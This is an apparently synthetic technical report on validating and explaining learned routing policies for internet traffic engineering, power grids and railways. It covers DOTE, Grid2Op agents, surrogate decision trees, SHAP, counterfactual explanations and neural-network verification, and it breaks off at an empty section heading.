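# Validation, Safeguards and Accountability for Learned Routing Policies in Critical Infrastructure

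## What a learned routing policy is and where it is used

A learned routing policy is a trained neural network that maps the state of an infrastructure network to a decision about paths, switching or order of passage. The infrastructure may be part of the internet, a power grid, a railway or a city's streets. Engineers model all four as graphs, in which edges join nodes and each edge has a capacity, the most it can carry. The four differ in what flows along the edges and in how much control the operator (the organisation that runs the network) has over where it goes.

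On the internet, the nodes are routers or whole data centres, and the edges are links with capacities in bits per second. Routing means choosing the path that each packet takes. Companies that run their own wide-area networks (WANs) between data centres also divide the traffic between each pair of sites among several paths so that no link overloads, which is called traffic engineering. On a railway, the edges are sections of track, and a section holds only as many trains as the required separation allows. Routing covers a train's path, platform, speed and place in the order at a junction, within the limits of the interlocking, the signalling logic that prevents conflicting movements. On roads, drivers choose their own routes, and the operator influences the flow mostly by setting how long the traffic lights stay green for each approach to an intersection.

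A power grid fits this picture least well because nobody can send electricity to a chosen destination. Its nodes are substations and its edges are transmission lines, each with a thermal limit above which the line overheats and sags towards the ground. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey of the field, explains that physical laws determine how power divides among the lines. When one line drops out, its flow moves onto the others, which may overload in turn. Operators must therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits even after the loss of any single component.

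Their two main options are redispatch, which changes how much each generator produces, and topology actions, which change switches and leave generation alone. Redispatch works but costs money. Inside a substation, lines, generators and consumers connect to one of several busbars, the conductors that join them electrically. When everything is joined, the substation acts as a single node. Moving some of the connections to a second busbar splits it into two nodes and shifts the flows on the surrounding lines. This topology action costs next to nothing, but the number of possibilities makes choosing one difficult. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) counts 178 single actions for a test grid with only 14 substations, but some 390 billion topologies that combinations of them can produce.

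### Observation, action and reward

A policy's input is an observation, which consists of the measurements that reach it, such as the load on every power line or the traffic between every pair of sites over the last hour. An observation may differ from the true state of the network because sensors fail, readings arrive late, and some quantities are never included in the input. The output is an action, such as a set of fractions that divide traffic among paths, or one switching operation from a list of two hundred. The policy computes the action from the observation through layers of simple arithmetic whose coefficients, called weights, are set during training.

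In supervised training, engineers pair each recorded situation with a correct answer, perhaps computed by a slow but exact solver. They feed a situation through the neural network, compare the output with the correct answer and express the difference as a single number, the loss. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way and goes on to the next batch of situations. After many thousands of rounds, the engineers test the network on situations they kept out of training.

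Reinforcement learning needs no right answers. It does need something to act on, usually a simulator, since an untrained policy on a live grid would be a danger to everyone connected to it. The simulator supplies an observation, the policy outputs an action, and the simulator computes what happens next together with a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Over many episodes the training program adjusts the weights so that actions with good consequences become more likely. "Good" has a precise meaning here, a high expected discounted return:

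E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Apart from the list of permitted actions, the reward is the main place where the designers' intentions enter the process. A policy with a high return has done well by that number, and whether it has done well by the operator depends on how the designers chose the reward.

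### DOTE: from recent traffic to path splits

Operators of large wide-area networks (WANs) have traditionally decided how to split traffic across paths in two stages. They estimate demand for the next few minutes, then use an optimisation program, typically a linear program, to compute the best split for that estimate. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri et al., 2023) proposed merging the two stages. Its system, DOTE (Direct Optimization for Traffic Engineering), computes the split directly from recent traffic. DOTE is old by the field's standards, but researchers still compare newer designs against it, and it is simple enough to follow from end to end.

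The case against prediction rests on a small example. Sites A and B both send traffic to D, either directly or through C, and every link has capacity 1. In each interval, one site, chosen at random, has a demand of 5/3 and the other has a demand of 5/6. The forecast with the smallest average error is 5/4 for both, and the best split for that forecast sends two thirds of each site's traffic directly. The busier site then puts 10/9 on its direct link and overloads it. Sending 60% directly and 40% through C overloads no link, whichever site is busier. The best single forecast therefore leads to the wrong split, because it minimises the error in the demands rather than the load on the links.

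DOTE's input is the last twelve demand matrices, each recording how much traffic every site sent to every other during an interval of a few minutes. Five fully connected layers turn these into one number per path, which determines the fraction of traffic that path takes. The training data includes the demand matrix that came next in each historical case, so the training program can compute how full each link would have been under the proposed splits. The loss is the maximum link utilisation, meaning traffic divided by capacity on the fullest link. Every operation between the weights and the loss has a usable derivative, so the program can calculate directly how to change the weights, average over a batch of cases, and take a step. This is not strictly supervised training, because no solver's answer serves as the target. It is also not reinforcement learning, which Perry and colleagues regard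 as "overkill" for a problem where the loss can be differentiated directly.

For any given demands, the maximum link utilisation is a convex function of the splits, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Perry and colleagues use this property to prove that training converges to the best possible policy, given unlimited data and a function flexible enough to represent any mapping. Neither condition holds in practice. The proof also assumes that traffic in use follows the same statistical pattern as traffic in the archive. A departure from that pattern is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

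Perry and colleagues tested DOTE offline on recorded traffic from the research networks Abilene and GEANT and from Microsoft's WAN, using the first three quarters of each record for training and the rest for testing. DOTE's maximum link utilisation was up to 25% better than the alternatives' at the median and up to 170% better at the 99th percentile. It came close to that of an oracle with perfect knowledge of future demands. On the full Microsoft network, DOTE took ten hours to train and then 0.2 seconds per decision, compared with one second for the linear program. When they randomly raised or lowered each demand on GEANT by up to 35%, DOTE stayed within 3.8% of the oracle. After four weeks without retraining, it was still within a few per cent of the optimum on average on Abilene and GEANT. These are good results, but recorded traffic, even with random changes, is a milder test than demands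 constructed to make DOTE fail.

### When a capacity changes

If a path fails completely, DOTE relies on the sending end to shift the traffic proportionally onto the surviving paths. But a policy whose only input is traffic demands can't respond when a link loses just part of its capacity. Suppose that nine units of traffic must cross between two sites over two parallel links, with capacities of 10 and 5. A policy that sends 6 units over the first and 3 over the second loads both to 60%, and no other split has a lower maximum. If the second link then loses some of its equipment and its capacity drops to 2 while demands stay the same, the policy still sends 3 units over that link, which can now carry only 2.

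| | First link | Second link | Fullest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original capacities (10 and 5), split 6/3 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second link reduced to 2, split still 6/3 | 60% | 150% | 150% |
| Second link reduced to 2, split 7.5/1.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The second link now cannot carry a third of the units sent to it, even though the neural network is working as trained and the two links together have more than enough capacity for all nine units. The regret, which is the gap between a policy's result and the best achievable result under the same conditions, is 75 percentage points of utilisation.

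DOTE has this weakness by design. *Geminet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DOTE does not model nodes, links, capacities or paths, and assumes that all of them are static. In practice, they change often. *GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from Google, reports hundreds of changes in link capacity every day on one large cloud WAN, in addition to link failures.

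A controller without a neural network can also go wrong in this way. Meta's backbone consists of eight parallel networks, or planes, and used to split traffic equally among them regardless of capacity. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with seven planes of capacity 5 and one of capacity 3. With equal shares, no plane can carry more than 3 units without overloading the weakest one, so only 24 of the 38 units are usable. Taking the weakest plane out of service raises the total to 35. These figures are illustrative, but the congestion occurred on the live network, and on-call engineers had to handle it by hand until Meta introduced unequal shares.

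Later neural designs take the shape of the network into account to varying degrees. *Teal* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) used a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of the graph, and then improved its output with a round of conventional optimisation, but it still assumes a fixed set of paths. HARP, a more recent design, copes with changing topologies, but Liu and colleagues found that training it on a network of 754 nodes took more than 80 gibibytes of graphics memory. Their own system, Geminet, needs less than 10. It learns a small rule that uses quantities such as link utilisation to improve a traffic split step by step, and the same rule applies to any topology. Liu and colleagues evaluated Geminet on datasets from WANs and data centres, not in live operation. Including link capacities in the input helps only if the readings are correct.

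### Grid agents and the competition

The common testing ground for power grid policies is Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. In 2019 RTE launched a competition, Learning to Run a Power Network, to interest reinforcement learning researchers in grid operation, and further rounds followed until 2023. Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. At each step it gives the agent (the usual word for a policy in this setting) an observation, receives an action, and computes the reward and the next state of the grid. A blackout ends the episode.

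De Mol and colleagues, two of whom work for the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, use a fairly typical set-up. The observation consists of the current topology, the load on each line as a fraction of its capacity, the power flow at both ends of each line, how long any line has been overloaded, and all production and consumption. An action reconfigures a substation. The reward grows with the square of the margin between each line's flow and its limit. In some runs, a simulated opponent disconnects a random line for four hours at a time.

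A fixed rule keeps the agent idle, though, as long as every line is below 95% of its capacity. Other fixed rules reconnect lines that have tripped and return the grid to its original layout in the small hours, when demand is low. The trained neural network acts only when the grid is at risk, so a score for such a system measures the rules and the network together.

Most entrants preferred what van der Sar and colleagues call model-free methods, which learn reactions from experience without planning ahead, because they are easier to build and tune. The survey's own agent, Rainbow PPO, is model-free. It combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with an adapted reward and supporting hand-written rules. The main alternative is based on AlphaZero, a chess and Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.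 An agent of this type won the 2022 round, and a PPO agent won in 2023.

In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches on the 14-substation grid, which has 20 lines and 203 distinct topology actions. Their AlphaZero-style agent stays idle until a line reaches 98% of its capacity. It then runs up to 250 simulations of possible action sequences and looks for the one that keeps the grid running longest. The neural network learns from the first action of that sequence. A full episode lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

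| Agent | Average steps survived | Share of the 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (an early reinforcement-learning method) | 89 | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, generation changes only | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| PPO, topology actions | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| PPO with staged training | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| Rainbow PPO | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
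| AlphaZero-style, survival reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

In the first two rows, a poorly trained policy kept the grid running for about seven hours, while leaving the switches alone would have kept it running for nearly three days. The gain from 92.8% to 98.4% came from simplifying the reward. Zetto and colleagues replaced a reward based on line loads and disconnected lines with one that gives 1 for every step the grid stays up and 0 for a blackout or an illegal action.

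The paper describes the benchmark as effectively solved. That is fair for this small grid, with some reservations. An average below 100% means that some of the simulated months still ended in a blackout. The figures for the top three agents are averages of the peak performance in each of four runs, so they overstate typical performance. It is also unclear whether the agents had seen the test scenarios during training, because the method section says these were held out but the caption to the results mentions 101 training scenarios. Real transmission grids are also much larger, with thousands of nodes.

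It is unclear how much of the success is due to the neural network. A variant that searched without learned guidance survived 7,220 steps on average and needed 25 million training steps to do so, compared with about 40 million for the baseline. Hand-written expert systems had also placed in the top three in several rounds of the competition. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

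### What operators run today

None of the grid agents above has been used outside a simulator. The closest tools in real control rooms search for useful topology actions and propose them to staff, and most of these tools are conventional software. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 review by NESO, the body that operates Britain's electricity system, found such tools partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators, with recorded savings of up to $100 million. However, their use was confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and none yet handled thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. Only "a handful" of operators had begun to introduce machine learning. NESO lists several drawbacks of machine learning, including fragility when the network changes, lower accuracy on unfamiliar data and the continuing need for a human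 in the loop.

Railways are at an earlier point, as far as the published record goes. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, including staff of the Swiss and German national railways, describes control centres where skilled dispatchers watch the traffic around the clock and reschedule trains when something goes wrong. The railways are exploring several degrees of automation, from an AI assistant that works out a new schedule with a dispatcher to a system that detects the problem, chooses a response and executes it while supervisors adjust settings such as priorities and delay thresholds. In aviation, the comparable task is splitting and merging sectors of airspace as traffic changes, and supervisors still decide alone, without an integrated support tool. The paper does not cover road traffic, and this report leaves open how widely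 cities have put learned traffic-light control into service.

The production systems on record for routing internet traffic use conventional algorithms, although the internet would seem the easiest place to start with learned routing, since central controllers already recompute paths every few minutes and a bad traffic split loses packets rather than endangering lives. Google reported an algorithm called Waterfill for its B4 network, and Microsoft reported an approximate linear program for SWAN. Both approximate because exact solutions are too slow. On the large WANs that Bothra and colleagues studied, an exact solution takes around 350 seconds, by which time traffic has drifted some 20% from the demands used in the calculation. A Waterfill variant finishes in about two seconds and reaches 92% of the optimum. Closing that gap would be valuable, because a few per cent of efficiency can be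 worth more than $100 million a year to a big operator.

Neural networks are fast enough to compete for this job, and Bothra and colleagues grant that they "show promise". But their comparison excludes neural networks because the existing ones do not support max-min fairness, the objective that many operators use. Max-min fairness first raises the smallest allocation as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. DOTE's loss does not include this objective. Liu and colleagues give other reasons why neural traffic engineering remains impractical in production. A model with a fixed input and output becomes unusable when the set of paths changes, and while it retrains, the operator has to fall back on the slower solver that the model was supposed to replace. Operational WANs can have tens of topology changes within a few weeks.

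Writing from Amazon Web Services, Alam, Kolar and Thottan (2024), in *Towards AI/ML-Driven Network Traffic Engineering*, call the success of automated action by AI in networking "arguably underwhelming" compared with its success in vision and language. They commonly see AI raise alerts or make local decisions, for example about one congested device, but not coordinate routing across a large operational network. At Meta, Iqbal and colleagues describe central controllers that compute paths from the topology and the demands. The website of FABRIC, a research testbed, presents more ambitious work on a reinforcement-learning agent that would adapt routes to current traffic, packet loss and broken links during large scientific data transfers.

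No internet operator appears to have said publicly that a neural policy routes its production traffic. This is only weak evidence that no operator uses one, because companies do not have to publish how their controllers work, and a system described only in outline could include a neural component.

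## Why the decisions of a neural network are hard to explain

An engineer can print out every weight and intermediate number a learned routing policy used to move traffic off a link, but the printout will not contain a reason for the move that anyone could check. People often call such policies "black boxes", a term that covers three separate difficulties, and a given policy may have only one of them.

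One reason a neural network's decisions are hard to explain is that its weights do not read as rules. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes a PPO agent trained for the simulated 14-substation grid. The agent has two layers of 256 artificial neurons, which is small by current standards. The connections between those two layers alone have 65,536 weights, and no single weight stands for a power line, a limit or a switching rule. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) points out that the output can also jump after a small change in the input. A policy's action in one state therefore guarantees little about its action in a similar one.

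Often, even experts do not know the best action, and reinforcement learning provides no correct answers to check a decision against. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) trained a grid agent on an expert agent's scores for several workable actions in each state, and the trained agent outperformed the expert agent in simulation. Disagreement with an expert therefore does not prove that a decision is wrong. There may not even be a single best action, since line loads compete with other aims such as N-1 security, and GridOptions, a support tool in one grid control room, offers operators several plans, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

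Finally, the benefit of an action may come only many steps later. With five-minute steps and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common choice, a reward that arrives just over eight hours later still counts 37% as much as an immediate one. A switching action at noon may make sense only because of the evening peak, which the noon observation does not contain.

DOTE, the traffic-splitting network from the previous section, is hard to explain only because its weights are unreadable. Its training scores each split only on the next interval, and once that interval's demands are recorded, a linear program can compute what the best split would have been.

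### The same decision from an optimisation program

Take again the two parallel links that carry nine units of traffic, with capacities of 10 and 5, and suppose that the second link's capacity drops to 2. An optimisation program for the new split looks like this:

minimise u
subject to x₁ + x₂ = 9, x₁ ≤ 10u, x₂ ≤ 2u, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0

where x₁ and x₂ are the traffic on each link and u is the utilisation of the fullest link. The answer is the 7.5/1.5 split from the previous section. It may surprise an engineer, because it raises the load on the healthy link from 60% to 75%. But adding the two capacity limits gives 9 ≤ 12u, so no split can bring u below 0.75. Anyone who still dislikes the answer has to argue with the objective or the constraints, and both are there to read.

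*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) states that optimisation-based controllers can be easier to audit than learned policies "for some tasks". Such controllers can still be wrong. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a grid controller that combines simulated look-ahead with an optimisation program. It completed 706 of 764 simulated one-week scenarios on a grid with 186 lines, compared with 682 without the optimisation program and 152 when no action was taken. On the competition's own platform, however, the code calculated its sensitivity factors, which estimate how line flows respond to a change, from an object that the platform never updated, so the factors always reflected the initial topology. Someone who reads the code can find that fault and explain it in a sentence. If a neural network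 had learned to ignore topology changes, no particular line of code would contain the fault.

### Fitting a decision tree to the policy's choices

Now suppose a neural policy makes the rerouting decision. It observes the demand and both capacities, then either keeps two thirds of the traffic on the first link or reroutes so that the first link carries five sixths. The second link has five pieces of equipment, each providing one unit of capacity. Rerouting lowers the load on the fullest link once the second link is down to 3 units or fewer. Demand does not affect which split is better, because it scales the load on both links by the same factor. With a demand of 9 and 2 units of capacity left on the second link, the policy reroutes. The decision is right, but the engineer still wants to know why the policy made it.

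The oldest of the usual methods fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A program records the policy's choices in many states, finds the single test that best separates "keep" from "reroute", and repeats the search within each group. Here it might return only the test "is the second link's capacity 3 or less?" But if equipment in the records always failed at busy times, "is the demand above 8?" would separate the two choices just as well. The program cannot determine whether the neural network responds to capacity or demand.

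Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, adapted the method to network controllers in a system called Metis. A tree that controls a network makes small errors, which lead to states that are missing from the records. In those states Metis hands control back to the neural network and adds its choices to the training data. It then resamples the data so that a state s appears with a probability proportional to

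V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected return if the policy carries on from s, and min Q(s, a) is the expected return after the worst available action. States in which a mistake would be expensive thus get more weight. A last step prunes the tree.

The Metis trees matched 84.3% of the decisions of Pensieve, which picks the bitrate of streamed video, and 93.6% of the decisions of a policy that schedules long data flows. Performance in tests fell by less than 2%. However, the trees had 200 and 2,000 leaves (end points) respectively, and a tree with 2,000 leaves does little to explain a policy's decisions.

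Trustee, from *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022), is designed to produce smaller trees and works with any type of model. In its suggested configuration, it fits 50 trees to random samples of the data, each time adding the cases that the last tree got wrong. It keeps the most faithful tree and prunes it to the ten branches that cover the most cases. It repeats this process ten times and outputs the tree that agrees best with the other nine. On seven published models, mostly traffic classifiers rather than controllers, fidelity was between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement.

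One of those trees had just three tests and reproduced every decision of a neural network that separates VPN traffic from other traffic. The tests read bytes whose meaning differed between the two classes only because most of the VPN recordings lacked one type of header. Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes in the VPN samples. If the network had relied on them as the tree did, it would have misclassified every altered sample, but its accuracy did not change. Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. The tree had exposed a real shortcut, but the network depended less on those three bytes than the tree suggested.

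### Measuring which inputs moved the decision

Input attribution starts from a single decision and divides the credit for it among the inputs. The usual tool is SHAP, which compares the actual state with a reference state. Suppose that the policy computes a score for rerouting and that an engineer tries every mixture of a quiet reference state (demand 6, capacity 5) and the actual one (demand 9, capacity 2):

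| Demand | Second link's capacity | Score for rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.9 |

If the capacity changes first, it adds 0.5 to the rerouting score and the demand then adds 0.3. If the demand changes first, it adds 0.1 and the capacity then adds 0.7. SHAP averages over both orders and assigns 0.6 to the capacity and 0.2 to the demand. A quarter of the increase therefore came from the demand, which should not matter. The decision was correct, so the engineer would not have learned this from the result.

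She recognised the problem only because she already knew that demand was irrelevant. That knowledge is harder to get in a network with hundreds of inputs. Patel, Han and colleagues (2024) object in *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* that lists of top inputs leave operators with low-level data and much manual analysis. Correlated inputs also make the scores less trustworthy, since changing one while holding the other fixed may create a state that never occurs.

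Metis includes a version of attribution for learned routing. It gives every pairing of a path with one of its links a mask value between 0 and 1, collects the values in a matrix W, and looks for the W that minimises

D + λ₁‖W‖ + λ₂H(W)

D measures how far the routing changes when the masks weaken the inputs. ‖W‖ is the sum of the masks, H(W) is smallest when each mask is close to 0 or 1, and the two λs set the balance among the three terms. The routing depends on the pairings that keep a high mask. Meng and colleagues applied this method to RouteNet*, a learned routing optimiser, on the simulated NSFNet topology. The highest mask, 0.886, was on the first link of a path that was shorter than its alternatives. Another high mask was on a link that let traffic avoid a congested one. The method outputs only the mask values, and "shorter" and "less congested" are the researchers' interpretations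 of them.

The masks also give a useful hint to an engineer who has to move a flow by hand, but they are not reliable enough to replace a measurement. A low mask where an alternative path branches off should mean that leaving the original path there does little harm. In 72% of about 750 comparisons, the alternative with the lower mask had the lower latency, and another 19% were close to the dividing line.

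Railways use related methods, mostly for tasks other than route choice. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports explanations of single predictions in production-grade software that recognises trackside signals, and describes using them to find the root cause of incidents. *Explaining Decision-Making in Railway Route Decision Using SHAP And Machine Learning* applies SHAP to route choice, but its model is an ensemble of decision trees, not a neural network.

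### Finding the nearest input that would have changed it

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the observation that would have led to a different decision. A program finds it by varying the inputs and keeping the smallest variation that changes the decision. For the two links, it might report that the policy would have kept the old split if the second link had still had 4 units of capacity, which is the right threshold. If the program had instead reported a demand of 7 rather than 9, the engineer would know that the policy was reacting to the wrong input.

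Which alternative is closest depends on how the designers weigh a unit of demand against a unit of capacity. The alternative also has to be possible, and a capacity of 3.4 is not if equipment fails in whole units. *RACCER* (2023) adds requirements for sequential decisions. It searches the tree of possible futures for alternatives that the system could reach, and it takes later outcomes into account. This partly addresses the problem of delayed rewards.

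A comparison can also hold the conditions fixed and change the controller. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) compares a policy's whole run with that of a conventional method that did well under the same conditions, and turns the differences into readable rules. The rules showed that Pensieve tends to pick unsustainable bitrates when bandwidth drops, and that Park, a load balancer, favours slow servers that are already overloaded. Dispatchers may find this kind of comparison the most natural, because it shows them an alternative that would have worked better.

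### Agreement on ordinary days

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. A decision tree that agrees with it 95% of the time differs from it on about 14 of them. If 1% of the decisions, or about three a day, involve serious capacity losses, the tree could differ from the controller on all of those and still agree with it 95% of the time overall.

High average agreement between a neural network and a simpler model can come from very repetitive data. In the decision tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted to their grid agent, a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always recommends the same reconfiguration of one substation. Overall, the tree matched the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of cases. Agreement rises to 99.9% if a match with any of the agent's top three actions counts, but such a match does not explain why the agent chose one of those actions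 over the others. The tree also depends mainly on which busbar each element is connected to, whereas the loading of one line had the most influence on the neural network.

Hè and colleagues argue that surrogate trees lose accuracy in the rare conditions where the worst failures occur. Trustee adds to this problem because it is designed to drop rare branches as artefacts of the training data. Dropping them is sensible when the aim is to catch a shortcut that affects most decisions, but not when a policy fails only on a few bad days. Metis instead resamples the data to give more weight to states where mistakes do the most harm, but it can only do this for states that are in the records.

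Jacobs and colleagues caution that Trustee can prove that a model has a flaw, but failing to find one does not prove that the model is sound. Assurance over a whole range of inputs requires formal verification. A tree can still be a very good source of leads. One of theirs led them to notice that, in a standard dataset, connections in a certain attack always stayed open. They generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection, and the classifier, which had a perfect score on the original data, missed all of them.

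### Policies that are readable from the start

Because a tree may misrepresent the policy, an operator could run the tree instead of the neural network. The tests in the tree are then the actual reasons for each decision, and there is no need to check how closely the tree matches the network.

Training a good tree directly is difficult because the usual method adjusts weights in small steps, and a yes-or-no test can't be adjusted gradually. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) instead treat the choice of tree as an optimisation problem, which they still call challenging. Dmitruka and Freivalds first trained a neural network, then fitted the tree to the network's choices in states where some line was above 85% of its limit, and let the tree run the simulated grid by itself.

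| Controller | Average steps survived (of 6,048) | Runs that lasted three weeks (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,584 | 3 |
| PPO neural network | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree (100 leaves) | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 4,728 | 59 |

The readable tree outperformed the neural network it was trained to imitate. But that network was weak, having trained for 200,000 steps, while the search-based agents of Zetto and colleagues needed tens of millions on a grid of the same size. Dmitruka and Freivalds attribute part of the gain to the network choosing at random among actions it rated about equally, whereas the tree always chooses the same action for the same input. It is still unclear whether a tree this small could match a strong agent. In one run, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Because it mostly tests switch positions, it may also respond in the same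 way to very different loads, though an engineer can at least see that weakness by reading the tree.

The other problem is that decision trees can become too large to explain anything. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds this with the trees for shields, the separate components that block unsafe decisions, and proposes a hierarchy of smaller trees.

Hybrid methods keep part of the neural network. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the European project AI4REALNET, reports that combining reinforcement learning with decision trees improves interpretability, but gives no performance figures. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) separates deciding when to dispatch a train from choosing its route in a simulated railway. A dispatcher could then tell which decision had caused a delay, but both decisions still come from learned policies whose weights people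 cannot interpret.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

Recent tools try to explain decisions in terms engineers already use. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains a controller's decisions through networking concepts instead of raw inputs, with a fidelity of 93% to 99%. Patel, Han and colleagues use these explanations to debug unintended behaviour and identify distribution shift. *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst) objects that Agua assumes its list of concepts is complete and has no way to check. An explanation could therefore sound plausible but omit a concept that mattered to the decision.

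In *SymbXRL*, Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) describe mobile-network controllers in logical rules. They judged the rules' clarity themselves, but also used the rules to steer a controller, which raised its median cumulative reward by 12%. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) converts written explanations into rules and measures how well the rules perform, with satisfactory results on some tasks. These tests are better than asking whether an explanation looks convincing, but they don't show whether an engineer who had no part in building the tool would find a fault any sooner with it.

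Simpler methods might work as well. While working on Metis, Meng and colleagues discovered that Pensieve rarely picks two of its six bitrates. On a link where one of those two was always the best choice, Pensieve picked it 0.4% of the time. Counting how often each bitrate occurred revealed the fault, and that requires no explanation method. The tree was more useful for the repair. Adding extra examples of the missing bitrates to the tree's training data made the tree about 1% better than the original network on average.

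A fair trial of explanation tools would give people a faulty policy and compare how well they do with different tools. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a similar study in which participants looked for faults in a simulated driving agent, either by querying its behaviour or by watching fixed video summaries. Comparable trials with network engineers or train dispatchers are hard to find, although known faults such as Pensieve's missing bitrates would suit one.

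## Proving properties of a trained policy

A decision tree can agree with a policy on every recorded day and still miss the one on which the policy fails. Formal verification avoids this problem because it works on the neural network itself and covers every input in a stated range, whether or not that input has ever occurred. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts it with testing, where each test checks a single input. A verifier starts from a network f, a set X of permitted inputs and a property that the output should have, and has to settle whether

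f(x) has the property for every x in X

The verifier searches the input set X for an input that violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout X. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on it.

Properties of a trained policy can be proved even though nobody can read its weights as rules. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a trained network follows a precise sequence of instructions, as a program does, although no programmer wrote it. Many control networks consist of additions, multiplications by fixed weights and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The ReLUs cause most of the difficulty in verifying these networks.

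### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a policy chooses between paths A and B, where x₁ is how full path B is and x₂ is how full path A is. It prefers path A when

d = 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.2) + 0.1

is positive. Load on B above 50% counts in favour of A, and load on A above 20% counts against it. An engineer wants to prove that traffic stays on B, meaning that d is at most 0, as long as B is no more than 60% full and A is between 30% and 40% full. So x₁ lies in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.4].

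The verifier first applies the formula to these ranges. x₁ − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.1, and doubling gives 0 to 0.2. x₂ − 0.2 lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The lowest possible d is therefore 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the highest is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An upper bound of 0 or less would have proved the property, but 0.2 is inconclusive because this method takes the worst case at each step separately and can give bounds wider than the true range.

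The verifier next splits the range at x₁ = 0.5, where the first ReLU becomes active. Below that point, the first term is 0, so d = 0.3 − x₂. This lies between −0.1 and 0, which proves the property for this part of the range. Above that point, d = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.7, which reaches its maximum of 0.2 at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. The verifier returns that point as a counterexample.

The engineer now knows that traffic stays on B while B is at most half full, and has one exact case in which traffic moves to A, with B at 60% and A at 30%. That move looks sensible, so the policy may not be at fault and the property may have been too strict.

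In a real network, every ReLU that could go either way doubles the number of cases, so fifty of them give more than 10¹⁵. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, describe two ways of coping. One is mixed-integer programming, which hands the cases to a general-purpose optimiser. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, it replaces y = ReLU(z) with

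y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

where b is either 0 or 1. Choosing b = 0 forces y to be 0, and b = 1 forces y to equal z. In the example above, only the first ReLU needs a b, since the input of the second is always positive.

The other way, bound propagation, encloses each ReLU between two sloping lines. The resulting bounds are quick to compute but may be too loose to show whether the property holds. A program such as αβ-CROWN then adjusts the slopes and splits the range, much as the engineer's verifier did. Given unlimited time, this always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but a run that reaches its time limit returns "unknown", which is not evidence for or against the property.

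### whiRL: checks under nearly fixed conditions

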